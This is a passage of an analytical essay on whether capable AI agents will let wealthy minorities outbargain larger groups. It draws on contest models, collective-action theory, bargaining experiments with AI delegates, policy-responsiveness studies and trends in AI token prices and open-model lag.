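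A group doesn't need a strong agent to spot defectors who leave a record, since a simple check shows who has paid into a common fund. But if the landlord secretly offers one tenant $50 off her rent to abandon the strike, the advantage goes to whichever side's agent is better at hiding or finding such deals. Once the group finds a defector, it must respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that contributors who withdraw their own efforts to punish free riders also harm themselves. Penalties aimed at individuals avoid this. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites experiments by Fehr and Gächter in which people kept cooperating when they could punish one another.

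### When two organized groups compete

A well-organized group can still lose to a better-equipped one. Economists model such struggles as contests, in which each side spends effort that it can't get back and one side wins the prize. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) lists elections, lawsuits and lobbying for favours among the examples. In the version named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a side with effort *A* facing a side with effort *B* wins with probability

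*A*ʳ / (*A*ʳ + *B*ʳ).

The exponent *r* sets how much a lead in effort improves a side's chance of winning. A side that makes twice its opponent's effort wins 59% of the time if *r* is 0.5, 67% if *r* is 1 and 80% if *r* is 2. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests "rich-rewarding" if *r* is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" if it is below 1.

As an illustration, suppose 10 people with an agent capability of 10 face 90 people with a capability of 1. Assume that the 10 all want the same outcome, and that a group's effort is the sum of its participants' capabilities. If everyone takes part, the minority's effort is 100 and the majority's is 90. The table shows the minority's chance of winning:

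| Who takes part | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 51% | 53% | 55% |
| The whole minority and half the majority | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| Everyone, after the majority's capability rises to 3 | 38% | 27% | 12% |

The majority's capability might rise to 3 because cheap agents improve, or because the government guarantees everyone an agent of some minimum capability. The minority's agents would still be more than three times as good, but that would no longer make up for the minority's smaller size.

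If everybody's agents become ten times as capable, both groups' efforts grow tenfold and the odds stay the same. The improvement helps the majority only if it leads more of its members to take part. With 10 people against 90, the minority has the better chance when the ratio of its agents' capability to the majority's is more than nine times the share of the majority that takes part. If the whole majority takes part, the minority's agents must be more than nine times as capable. If half does, they must be more than four and a half times as capable. If only one in ten does, the minority is ahead even with equally capable agents. The minority therefore needs little or no lead in capability if Olson is right that members of large groups tend not to take part, and needs a very large one only if agents solve that problem.

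A ratio of 10 is probably far too high for a comparison of single agents. When Liang and Xu replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 on one side of a negotiation, that side's share of the surplus, divided by the other side's, rose only about 1.3-fold for a seller and 1.5-fold for a buyer. If a ratio of 1.5 carried over to the contest with *r* = 1, the 10 would win 14% of the time against all 90, but more than 60% against nine of them. A rich group could raise the ratio by running more agents, because a campaign has many separate jobs, such as writing to each council member and answering each objection.

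A group's result isn't always the sum of its members' efforts, either. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) notes that free riding depends partly on how members' efforts combine and on what members know. If one careless agent could reveal the tenants' plans to the landlord, the group would be only as secure as its weakest agent, and every new member would add risk.

### A coalition in a nanosecond

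Seb Krier expects agents to help large groups most. His Cosmos Institute essay imagines a factory that proposes to increase its emissions. The agents of 10,000 residents form a bargaining coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a joint price for accepting the pollution. He describes the coalition as a digital union that could counterbalance concentrated wealth. Today, he argues, a polluter is more likely to get away with building in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, because scattered people with little money can't afford to organize.

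Krier is right that the cost of finding and consulting 10,000 people has protected many polluters. Free riding is also less of a problem in his example, because the coalition can limit compensation to its members, whereas all the residents would breathe the cleaner air if it stopped the factory. But the residents can demand a price only if the law lets them refuse the pollution. Otherwise, their agents could form a coalition instantly and still have no right to sell. Krier accepts that society has to decide who starts with which rights, and that wealth affects the price people will accept. A poor farmer might sell cheaply because he needs cash now.

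One resident could also hold out for an absurd sum. In a similar example about a property developer, Krier proposes solving this problem with a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price she would accept, and software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Because everyone receives the same price, he argues, exaggerating gains an owner nothing and may prevent a deal.

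That works only if no owner's figure can affect the price. Suppose nine owners would accept $1,000 each and the tenth needs $5,000. If all ten must agree and all receive the same amount, the developer has to pay $50,000, although $14,000 would compensate everyone. A developer willing to pay only $30,000 would refuse. If the developer could afford more, the tenth owner would raise her payment by exaggerating. The club could pay people different amounts, but then every owner would have a reason to exaggerate, and those with better agents might do it more convincingly.

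Theory supports a limited version of Krier's hope. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) studied groups that succeed only if enough members take on a personal burden. They found that a simple organization of volunteers is close to the best possible arrangement for a large group. Where the chance of success falls towards zero as a group grows, organization makes it fall much more slowly, so even very large groups keep a real chance.

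In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, the same economists model people deciding over time whether to participate. Very large groups succeed either almost instantly, with minimal burden on participants, or not at all. The outcome depends on how quickly the number of participants needed grows with the group. A lawsuit that needs thirty tenants, whether the city has 1,000 or 100,000, is therefore a promising case for an instant coalition, while a rent strike that needs half of them is a poor one.

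Krier also says his scheme needs courts to enforce agreements and new systems to help many parties find one another. He concedes that easier coordination might let minorities hold majorities hostage. The owners of ten factories could form a coalition as quickly as the residents, and they would have fewer disagreements to settle.

### Experiments with agents in groups

No published experiment has pitted a small group with strong agents against a large group with weaker ones, so the third claim has not been tested directly. Other experiments show how easily agents coordinate as their numbers grow and how people behave when agents join a group.

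Imas and Krishnan simulated a market in which each AI agent started with one good, wanted another, and succeeded if it got it. Each agent could take one action per round. Barter worked in very small markets, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Adding a central planner helped only slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs produced a few more trades, but the agents never came to use the IOUs as money, even though they wrote in their conversations that money would be sensible. When the researchers set up an exchange with money, bids and offers, every attempt succeeded, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

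These results are evidence against coalitions forming spontaneously among thousands of agents, but much weaker evidence against coalitions formed on a purpose-built platform, which is closer to what Krier proposes. The simulated agents had to swap goods, which is harder in one respect than signing a joint demand because each agent needed a partner with the right good. Imas and Krishnan didn't vary the agents' capability, but changing the market's rules turned widespread failure into complete success. A good platform may therefore help a large group more than better agents would. Stronger models might also manage barter among 12 agents today, though the number of possible pairs would still grow with the square of the market's size.

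Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested what happens when everyone in a group has access to the same AI. Their results cover 243 people, who bargained in groups of three over coloured chips that each player valued differently. Each person played three games, each with a different form of help: an advisor that recommended moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, or a delegate that acted for the player. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, while the advisor and the coach made little difference. The delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

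The delegates don't seem to have exploited players who didn't use them. In games where a delegate was available, people who never let it make an offer gained about 22% more than players in the human-only games, and slightly more than those who used it. Zhu, Thain and colleagues warn that good bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves, and this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Everyone had the same model, so the result is relevant to what happens when organizing gets easier for everyone, but it can't show what would happen if some agents were better.

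It also shows an obstacle to coalitions that form in a nanosecond. Only 19% of participants said they would choose the delegate if they played again, compared with 44% for the advisor, and many wanted to stay in control. When participants had the delegate, they used it for just under half of their offers. A coalition of 10,000 agents can act immediately only if 10,000 people have given their agents permission to commit them. If most residents want to approve each step, the coalition will have to wait for its slowest members, and a group of ten will get everyone's approval much more easily.

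People may also treat those who send agents less well. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in which three players had 12 points to divide and any two could agree on a split. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled human. They were in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human, and about 71% of the earnings gap came from getting worse terms when they were included. Describing the AI as acting for a person changed the gap little.

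The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Players in *Choose Your Agent* couldn't tell when someone else was using AI, so they couldn't penalize it. Every player in the labelling experiment was human, so it measures prejudice or caution towards AI and can't show how a capable agent would have performed. A strong agent might make up the 18% loss, or avoid it if nobody knows it is an agent.

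The penalty was nearly twice as large in groups with two human-labelled players and one AI-labelled player as in groups with one human-labelled player and two AI-labelled players. This suggests the penalty would shrink as agents became normal. For now it would fall mainly on early users. If they are disproportionately well off, as Americans who pay for AI seem to be, the penalty would slightly reduce what a capable minority gains by sending agents to bargain with people who still represent themselves.

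## Whether crosscutting interests still restrain a capable minority

The fourth of the five claims is that crosscutting interests, which make opponents on one issue allies on another, won't stop a capable minority from getting its way. Ten landlords with excellent agents could organize overnight against a rent cap if they all wanted to, but one may also own a restaurant whose cooks can't afford to live nearby, and another may belong to the party that introduced the cap. The claim could still be true, either because the minority agrees on the issues it cares about most or because it benefits from divisions among everyone else.

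### What the owners of the best agents might agree on

If the people with the best agents are also rich, they probably share an interest in low taxes on wealth and strong protection for property. They may also want to keep their lead, because the better prices their agents get them depend largely on other people having worse agents. A rich person who understands this has a selfish reason to oppose public spending on agents for the poor.

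Rich people have less interest in keeping their lead in agent capability than it seems. They also bargain with one another, and a landlord bidding for a building would benefit if a rival bidder lost his agent. The companies that sell agents mostly want more customers, which puts their very rich owners at odds with anyone who wants to keep the best models scarce.

Rich people disagree about many other things. A steelmaker wants tariffs that raise a carmaker's costs. A developer wants to build flats that a wealthy neighbour wants to block. Rich people also belong to different churches and parties, and live in regions that compete for the same public money.

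Researchers know little about what very rich people want, because ordinary polls reach too few of them. Page, Bartels and Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area for *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013). Of these, 17% favoured heavy taxes on the rich to redistribute wealth, compared with 52% of the general public, and 19% thought the federal government should see to it that everyone who wants a job can find one, compared with 68%.

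With 83 people, chance could shift such percentages by eight or nine points, so the small sample doesn't explain gaps of 35 and 49 points. But the people who agreed to be interviewed may not be typical, and Chicago may not be typical either. Page and Bartels (2013), in *The 1% aren't like the rest of us*, called this a pilot study and wanted a national one that would show how wealthy people's views differ by region, industry and social background. Those differences would show how far crosscutting interests divide the rich. Even in this sample, about one person in six wanted heavy taxes on people like themselves.

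Technology entrepreneurs, who are likely to be among the first owners of very good agents, seem to have different views again. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed more than 600 of them for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* and found them liberal on redistribution and social issues but conservative on the regulation of business. A coalition of Chicago millionaires and Silicon Valley founders might therefore split over a wealth tax but stay united against rules for AI companies.

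### How a second issue can split a majority

Madison hoped that a variety of interests would stop a majority from oppressing a minority. The same variety can also stop a majority from passing an ordinary policy that most people want.

Suppose 100 people vote, 60 of them poor and 40 rich, and half of each group is religious. A proposed tax on the rich would pay for a benefit for the poor. If they vote on the tax alone and everyone follows their own financial interest, the tax passes 60 to 40.

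Suppose they have to choose between two parties, one offering the tax and secular schools, the other offering no tax and religious schools. The 30 religious poor voters and the 20 secular rich voters each like half of what either party offers, so they have to decide which issue matters more to them. If 20 of the 30 religious poor put religion first, and all the rich put the tax first, the party that offers the tax loses 40 to 60, even though nobody has changed their mind about the tax.

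Other priorities give very different results:

| Religious poor who put religion first | Secular rich who put religion first | Votes for the party offering the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 | 60 |
| 20 of 30 | 0 of 20 | 40 |
| 15 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 55 |
| 0 of 30 | 20 of 20 | 80 |

In the last row, the rich are the ones who split. The secular rich care more about schools than about their taxes, so they vote with the poor, and the tax passes by a wide margin.

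If *p* is the share of the religious poor who put religion first, and *q* is the share of the secular rich who do, the party offering the tax gets 60 − 30*p* + 20*q* votes. When *p* and *q* are equal, this comes to 60 − 10*p*, which never falls below 50, so crosscutting doesn't defeat the tax here. But if every rich voter puts the tax first, the tax loses when just 11 of the religious poor put religion first.

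It isn't obvious why poor people would be more easily distracted than rich people. If the tax costs each rich voter $9,000, each poor voter receives $6,000, which is probably a larger share of her income. But the rich voter may have an accountant who tells him exactly what he would pay, while the poor voter may doubt that the money will ever arrive. A cheap agent could help her a lot here by telling her what each party's programme would mean for her.

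In *Why the poor do not expropriate the rich*, Roemer (1998) studied the problem in a more general model, with one party representing poor voters and the other rich ones. If a redistributive tax is the only issue, and taxes don't discourage anyone from working, the party of the poor proposes a tax rate of 100%. But if voters also care enough about religion, the parties have to compete for people with middling religious views, so both offer the tax rate those people prefer.

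When tax revenue is shared equally, people with below-average incomes gain from the tax and people with above-average incomes lose. So if people with middling religious views are richer than average, both parties can end up proposing no tax as they compete for those votes, even though most voters would gain from one. If those people are poorer than average, the same competition should push taxes up. A single measure of how far religion crosscuts income, such as Selway's index, would miss this because the result depends on the incomes of people with middling religious views.

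Whoever decides which issues go together also has considerable power. In the example, a separate referendum on the tax would pass whatever people thought about schools, so opponents of the tax would much rather fight a general election, where they only need voters to be thinking about schools and don't have to persuade anyone that the tax is bad.

### Paying some opponents to desert the others

Someone can divide a majority without a second issue by paying part of it to stay out of the fight. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) uses this idea to explain how rulers who steal from nearly everybody stay in power in countries with weak institutions. Citizens have to cooperate to remove such a ruler, and he can prevent this by threatening to punish whoever proposes it and promising to reward whoever refuses to join.

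Suppose two groups each produce $100 a year, and the ruler takes $30 from each. Together they could remove him and keep everything. But if the first group proposes a revolt, he will confiscate its whole $100, take nothing from the second group and pay that group $10 for its loyalty. The second group would have $110 this year if it refused and $100 if it joined, so it refuses if it thinks only about this year. The first group expects this and never proposes the revolt. The ruler goes on collecting $60 a year and doesn't have to pay the $10.

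The threat is weaker against people who think ahead, because the second group would be back to $70 next year. Even if the ruler raised his offer to the first group's entire $100, the second group should still join the revolt as long as it values each year at more than about 77% of the year before. Poverty is therefore another weakness in bargaining, because a group that badly needs cash now is easier to buy off.

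A landlord can't confiscate a tenant's income, but he could refuse to renew the lease of anyone who proposes a rent strike and offer her neighbours a free month. A strong agent should be good at this, since it could estimate the smallest offer each tenant would accept and make forty different offers in a minute. Laws against retaliation would limit the threat if the tenants could enforce them. The tenants could also have their own agents compare offers, which would make favours harder to keep secret.

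Neither model involves AI, and both were built to explain something else. But they show that finding the rich divided over religion or trade wouldn't settle the fourth claim, because divisions among the poor may matter more.

### Whose preferences governments follow

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, tried to measure different groups' influence on US government policy. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes from national polls conducted between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether the change happened within four years. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side, using logarithms so that each additional group added less than the one before.

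The preferences of middle-income people, the preferences of affluent people and the positions of interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page tested them separately. In a model that included all three, the estimated effect of middle-income people's support fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the effect of affluent people's support fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. The model gives a policy change an 18% chance of being adopted when one in five affluent people favour it, and a 45% chance when four in five do. The chance stays at about 30% however many middle-income people are in favour. But the model explains only about 7% of the variation in whether changes were adopted.

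They also compared affluent people's positions with those of business groups and found almost no correlation (−0.02). Affluent people tended to want less government spending on almost everything, while drug companies, defence contractors and farmers lobbied for more spending in their own areas. In the model, affluent people and interest groups both had substantial influence and middle-income people had almost none, even though this sort of division should limit the power of the rich. Disagreement between powerful groups therefore doesn't automatically give everyone else control of the decision.

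It is hard to tell from the main result whose wishes count, because rich and middle-income people usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, re-examined the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of them. Of the 185 on which they disagreed, the affluent got their way on 98, or 53%, and the middle-income group on 87. With so few cases, the affluent group's underlying success rate could plausibly be between 46% and 60%.

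The rich did somewhat better than the middle-income group at getting policy changed. The government made 37% of the changes that only the rich favoured and 26% of those that only the middle-income group favoured, though the difference is of borderline statistical significance. The rich got 15 conservative changes and 8 liberal ones, including wider access to an abortion pill, over the objections of middle-income majorities. Branham and colleagues found that the poor did slightly worse than the other two groups, mainly because the rich and the middle-income group together blocked many of the policies that the poor wanted.

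Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, made a related argument about issues on which the two groups' levels of support differ. The policies most popular with middle-income people are usually also the most popular with the affluent, so policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that getting the policies you want is different from having influence over them. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, agreed that representation by coincidence can be worrying, but disagreed about how much of it there is and what it implies.

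This dispute matters for the pessimistic argument because new technology creates new issues. Rich and middle-income people may agree about Medicare and still disagree about whether taxpayers should fund agents for people who can't afford them, in which case their past agreement would offer no protection.

Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that Gilens and Page's statistical test is prone to underestimating middle-income people's influence by a wide margin. Gilens and Page replied that the simulated data behind his criticism didn't match their real data.

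In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, Enns (2026) found a problem with a method that Gilens used and many researchers have copied. Gilens looked only at policies where the income groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. This can make an influential group look powerless, even though it seems a sensible way to find out who wins.

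A reader gave a simple example in a comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”* (2026). Suppose 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich favour one policy, and the percentages are reversed for another. A government that gives both groups equal weight might have a 50% chance of adopting each policy. Anyone who looked only at these two policies would see the same chance of adoption whether a group's support was 30% or 70%, and would conclude that neither the poor nor the rich have any influence.

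Now suppose lobbyists raise the chance of the policy the rich prefer to 55% and lower the chance of the other to 45%. The rich then look influential, and the poor look as if their support makes a policy less likely, even though the government still gives the two groups' opinions equal weight. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

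Enns simulated a government that completely ignored either the rich or the poor. Even after he corrected for the paradox, the analysis still showed the ignored group having influence, because the two groups' opinions are so similar. He therefore doesn't conclude that rich and poor have equal influence. These data can't show which income group politicians follow, but they do show that policy responds to the public as a whole, even after accounting for interest groups.

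The affluent may still have one advantage despite the criticism, since changes they like more than poor people do are more likely to happen. In his exchange with Enns, Gelman says this sounds close to what Gilens and others originally believed. Enns doubts that it is an advantage at all. In 1986, 17% of affluent people and 6% of poor people wanted to cut Medicare by $700 million, and the affluent hardly benefit from a better chance of passing something most of them opposed. But the same pattern also gives them a better chance of getting policies they like a lot.

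Nobody in these studies is very rich. A family at the 90th percentile made about $155,000 in 2022. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn that much together. Some political networks of the super-rich expect members to donate more than that every year. Gilens and Page defended using the 90th percentile by showing that the views of the top 2% of earners correlate much more closely with those of the top 10% (0.91) than with those of the average person (0.69). But people with similar views can have very different amounts of influence. Gelman finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top, and Enns agrees, though neither has data that could show by how much.

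Studies from other countries haven't resolved the question. Schakel (2021) in the Netherlands and Mathisen (2022) in Norway also found that policy follows the affluent far more than the poor. If they are right, strict limits on private campaign money wouldn't be enough to equalize influence. But both used Gilens's approach, so Enns's criticism applies to them too. Enns also lists studies that found much more equal results, or found that policy sometimes comes closer to what the middle or even the bottom wants. One of these, Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013), compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how the state's richest and poorest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals, and found no evidence that poorer neighbourhoods were less represented.

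Polls also leave out anything that never becomes a public question. Another reader of Gelman's post suggests that a policy gets onto the agenda only if some faction of the richest 1% supports it. The rich would then disagree about nearly everything that politicians discuss, and their divisions would sometimes let everyone else decide the outcome, but only among options that some of the rich already support. This is only a hypothesis, and it would be hard to test.

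### Persuasion and the 2026 elections

In the example of the tax and the schools, someone who wanted to defeat the tax would have to get 11 poor voters to care more about religion. Until recently, talking to voters one at a time took many volunteers or a lot of money. AI may do it better and more cheaply. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

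People seem to be much harder to influence without their knowledge. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

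The weak effect of covert persuasion makes one danger less worrying, that the provider of a popular agent could quietly turn its users against a tax. But a small effect on many people can still decide a close vote. If a 1-point shift in opinion moved the vote by 1 point, it would turn a 50.5% majority into a 49.5% minority.

Open persuasion is powerful, but it requires people who are willing to talk, and the other side can talk to them too. Rich people would gain most if expensive agents persuaded much better than cheap ones, or if they could pay to reach far more voters. The two results don't show whether either is true, or whether AI can change which issue a voter puts first, which may be easier or harder than changing her mind about a tax. A tenants' union could use AI to raise small donations as a landlords' association could, and it might gain more because it has more people to ask and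 less money to begin with.

AI was an issue in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterms. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

Worries about AI companies can cut across party loyalty. A conservative parent and a left-wing trade unionist could both dislike what these companies do, for quite different reasons, and their complaints would then be harder to dismiss as one party's programme.

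The companies have money and access to excellent models, but nobody has shown that their campaigns used much better agents than their opponents did. Candidates' promises also don't show what they will do in office, when fewer people are watching.

### When crosscutting interests protect, fail or backfire

Crosscutting interests should protect people best when the minority needs many allies and voters can decide the issue on its own. In a city referendum on the rent cap, for example, the landlords need a majority, so they turn to other rich people for money and support. But the hospital can't recruit nurses if they can't afford to live nearby, and the restaurant owner has the same problem with cooks. These employers may well side with the tenants. Better agents would help the landlords find sympathetic employers quickly, but an agent that serves the hospital faithfully should advise it to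 support the cap. The tenants still have to vote, and the employers have to care more about staff than about any flats they own.

Public attention also helps restrain a capable minority. Gilens and Page cite the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's suggestion that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and few people notice it. A referendum draws in people who would never hear about an amendment to the city's rules on cleaning fees. Five landlords might get such an amendment through a committee without help from the hospital or anyone else.

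In private bargaining, the minority doesn't need allies. If each landlord's agent wins an extra $100 a month from each tenant, landlords as a group become richer without meeting. They can disagree about religion, tariffs and the mayor without affecting anyone's rent. A landlord can still go easier on a tenant from the same church, but their agents could settle the lease without the landlord finding out that the tenant goes there. People can tell their agents to protect a relationship, as one participant in Project Deal did, but only if they know that the relationship exists.

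The protection also fails on the few issues that unite most of the minority. Judging by the Chicago interviews, a wealth tax might be one, though the technology entrepreneurs would disagree. If such an issue matters enough to the members, they can cooperate on it while still fighting about everything else.

Crosscutting interests can help a minority instead of restraining it when they divide the majority more than the minority. In the city, that could happen if one mayoral candidate supported the rent cap and the other opposed it but promised to stop a hated motorway. Tenants beside the planned route would have to choose between the cap and stopping the motorway, while the landlords, most of whom live elsewhere, could vote against the cap without facing that choice. The landlords' agents would only have to identify the tenants near the route and keep talking to them about the motorway, without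 persuading any of them that rents should rise.

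## Whether the gap between rich and poor people's agents closes or grows

If the tenant's free agent negotiates as well as the landlord's within a year or two, the landlord's advantage won't have time to add up to much. The pessimistic argument therefore also depends on its fifth claim, that the gap lasts. This is probably false for many everyday tasks, because agents are getting cheaper so fast, but it is more plausible where agents compete directly.

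### Cheaper models and close followers

Krier points out in his Cosmos Institute essay that a billionaire's phone works no better than anyone else's. He expects agents to become a commodity too, with costs approaching zero, so work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might need only pennies of computing. He grants that access could be unequal in the short run. According to an opinion piece in Asia Times (2026), BlackBerry phones, email and broadband all began as office privileges before they spread, but AI is already departing from this pattern, partly because of scarcity.

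Prices so far support Krier's view. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It fell five- to tenfold a year for the most cost-effective models. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to competition and cheaper hardware. If the trend continued, a freelance project that takes $16 worth of Fable's tokens today would take $1.60 to $3.20 worth of tokens in a year.

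Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, calculates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold a year. The level of performance probably explains much of the difference. On one science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

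Businesses are paying less too. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. The average price its American customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Part of the fall came from price cuts, such as OpenAI's 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, and part from firms switching to simpler models. Between early August and September, frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% to 45%. If firms that can afford the best models find cheaper ones good enough, their wealth gives them less of an advantage than it could.

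Open-weight models also follow the frontier closely. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the release date of each major open model with the date when a public closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when it came out in November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and two evaluations by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), including CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), give longer lags:

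| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |

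The size of the gap between models depends heavily on the test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 92.9%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, the two scored 41.7% and 80.1%, respectively. The science questions are nearly too easy to separate the two models, and developers can also tune a model to tests they have seen. A negotiation with an unfamiliar landlord is probably more like the private test.

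The lag also isn't clearly shrinking. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. A user who keeps the same open model falls further behind until the next good one is released. Kimi's lag, for example, had grown from 64 to 93 days by December 3.

Few tenants will run an open model themselves, although Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier models within a year. Even among Ramp's business customers, only 3.6% use open or Chinese models. Open models can still help people who don't run them by forcing prices down. Du (2026) notes in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that DeepSeek-R1 entered the market at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1, an earlier model that also reasons before answering, cost $15.

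Features also spread to cheaper plans. OpenAI's dots moved from the expensive plans to the $20 plan in about three months, though they haven't reached the free one. But a tenant may always get new features a few months after the landlord does.

### Why lower prices may not be enough

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone won't close the emerging divide in access to intelligence.

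Arithmetic supports the warning. If the landlord spends $200 a month on tokens and the tenant spends $20, halving the price doubles what each can buy, and the landlord still gets ten times as much. The ratio shrinks only if the landlord runs out of useful things to do with the extra tokens. According to Roytburg, the top 1% of firms on Ramp's platform spend about $7,200 per employee per month, or 360 times the price of a $20 plan, though they cut that spending by nearly 10% in August. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Even rich organizations limit their spending, but at levels far above what most households could pay.

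The best models can also get more expensive to use while the previous best get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, mainly because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held spending constant, progress on the science test was only about half as fast. The fastest of these increases can't go on for long, because at eighteenfold a year a $16 project would cost more than $5,000 after two years, and most people would rather hire a person. Fable 5.2 does better work than the version it replaced and costs less per token.

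Du found a similar split in prices per token. The price of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed no steady decline. But Du defined these classes partly by price, with flagships costing more than $5 per million input tokens. A flagship whose price fell below that would tend to leave the class, which would hide some of the decline.

Prices might also stop falling. In a commentary summarized in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to supply tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand is growing about tenfold. If they are right, providers will have to ration tokens or charge more, and free users are the easiest to ration. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. But Ramp's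 customers were still paying less in September, three months after Emberson and Sevilla's commentary.

The history of rural electrification gives some reason for caution about waiting for a market to reach everyone. Axios reports that by 1930 nearly 90% of American urban homes had electricity, compared with about 10% of farms, because private utilities saw little profit in long rural lines. AI companies don't need to build a line to each customer, so basic agents should spread much more easily. But the companies may still have little reason to give poor customers the services that use the most computing power. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems and continued inequality in the most valuable uses. They also note that different aspects of an agent's quality needn't improve together. The tenant may get a very intelligent agent for free and still lack the landlord's data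 on recent leases.

### Tasks with a ceiling and contests without one

A tenant applying for a housing benefit needs an agent that fills in the form correctly. Once her agent can do this, a better one would not help her with the application. The same is true of cancelling a subscription or checking a lease against a clear legal rule. If prices fall far enough, everyone could afford an agent that does these tasks as well as they can be done. If the tenant's agent finds her a benefit worth $1,200 a year, that makes up for everything the landlord's agent won from her in the hypothetical lease.

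In litigation, trading and lobbying, each side does better by outdoing the other. A lawyer's agent can always look for another precedent, and the opponent's agent must then answer it. Agents on both sides can improve every year without changing who usually wins. This is the main weakness of the phone comparison, because a billionaire's phone doesn't make anyone else's less useful.

The same task can have a ceiling in one case and be part of a contest in another. Filling in a form has a ceiling if every eligible person receives the benefit, but it becomes part of a contest if 5,000 people apply for a city's 100 subsidized flats. Contests can have limits too. If the law plainly forbids the landlord's cleaning fee, his better agent shouldn't be able to get it upheld in court, though it might persuade the tenant not to sue.

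Mozilla's report estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. That ratio stays the same as long as the lag and the doubling time do, however good both kinds of model become.

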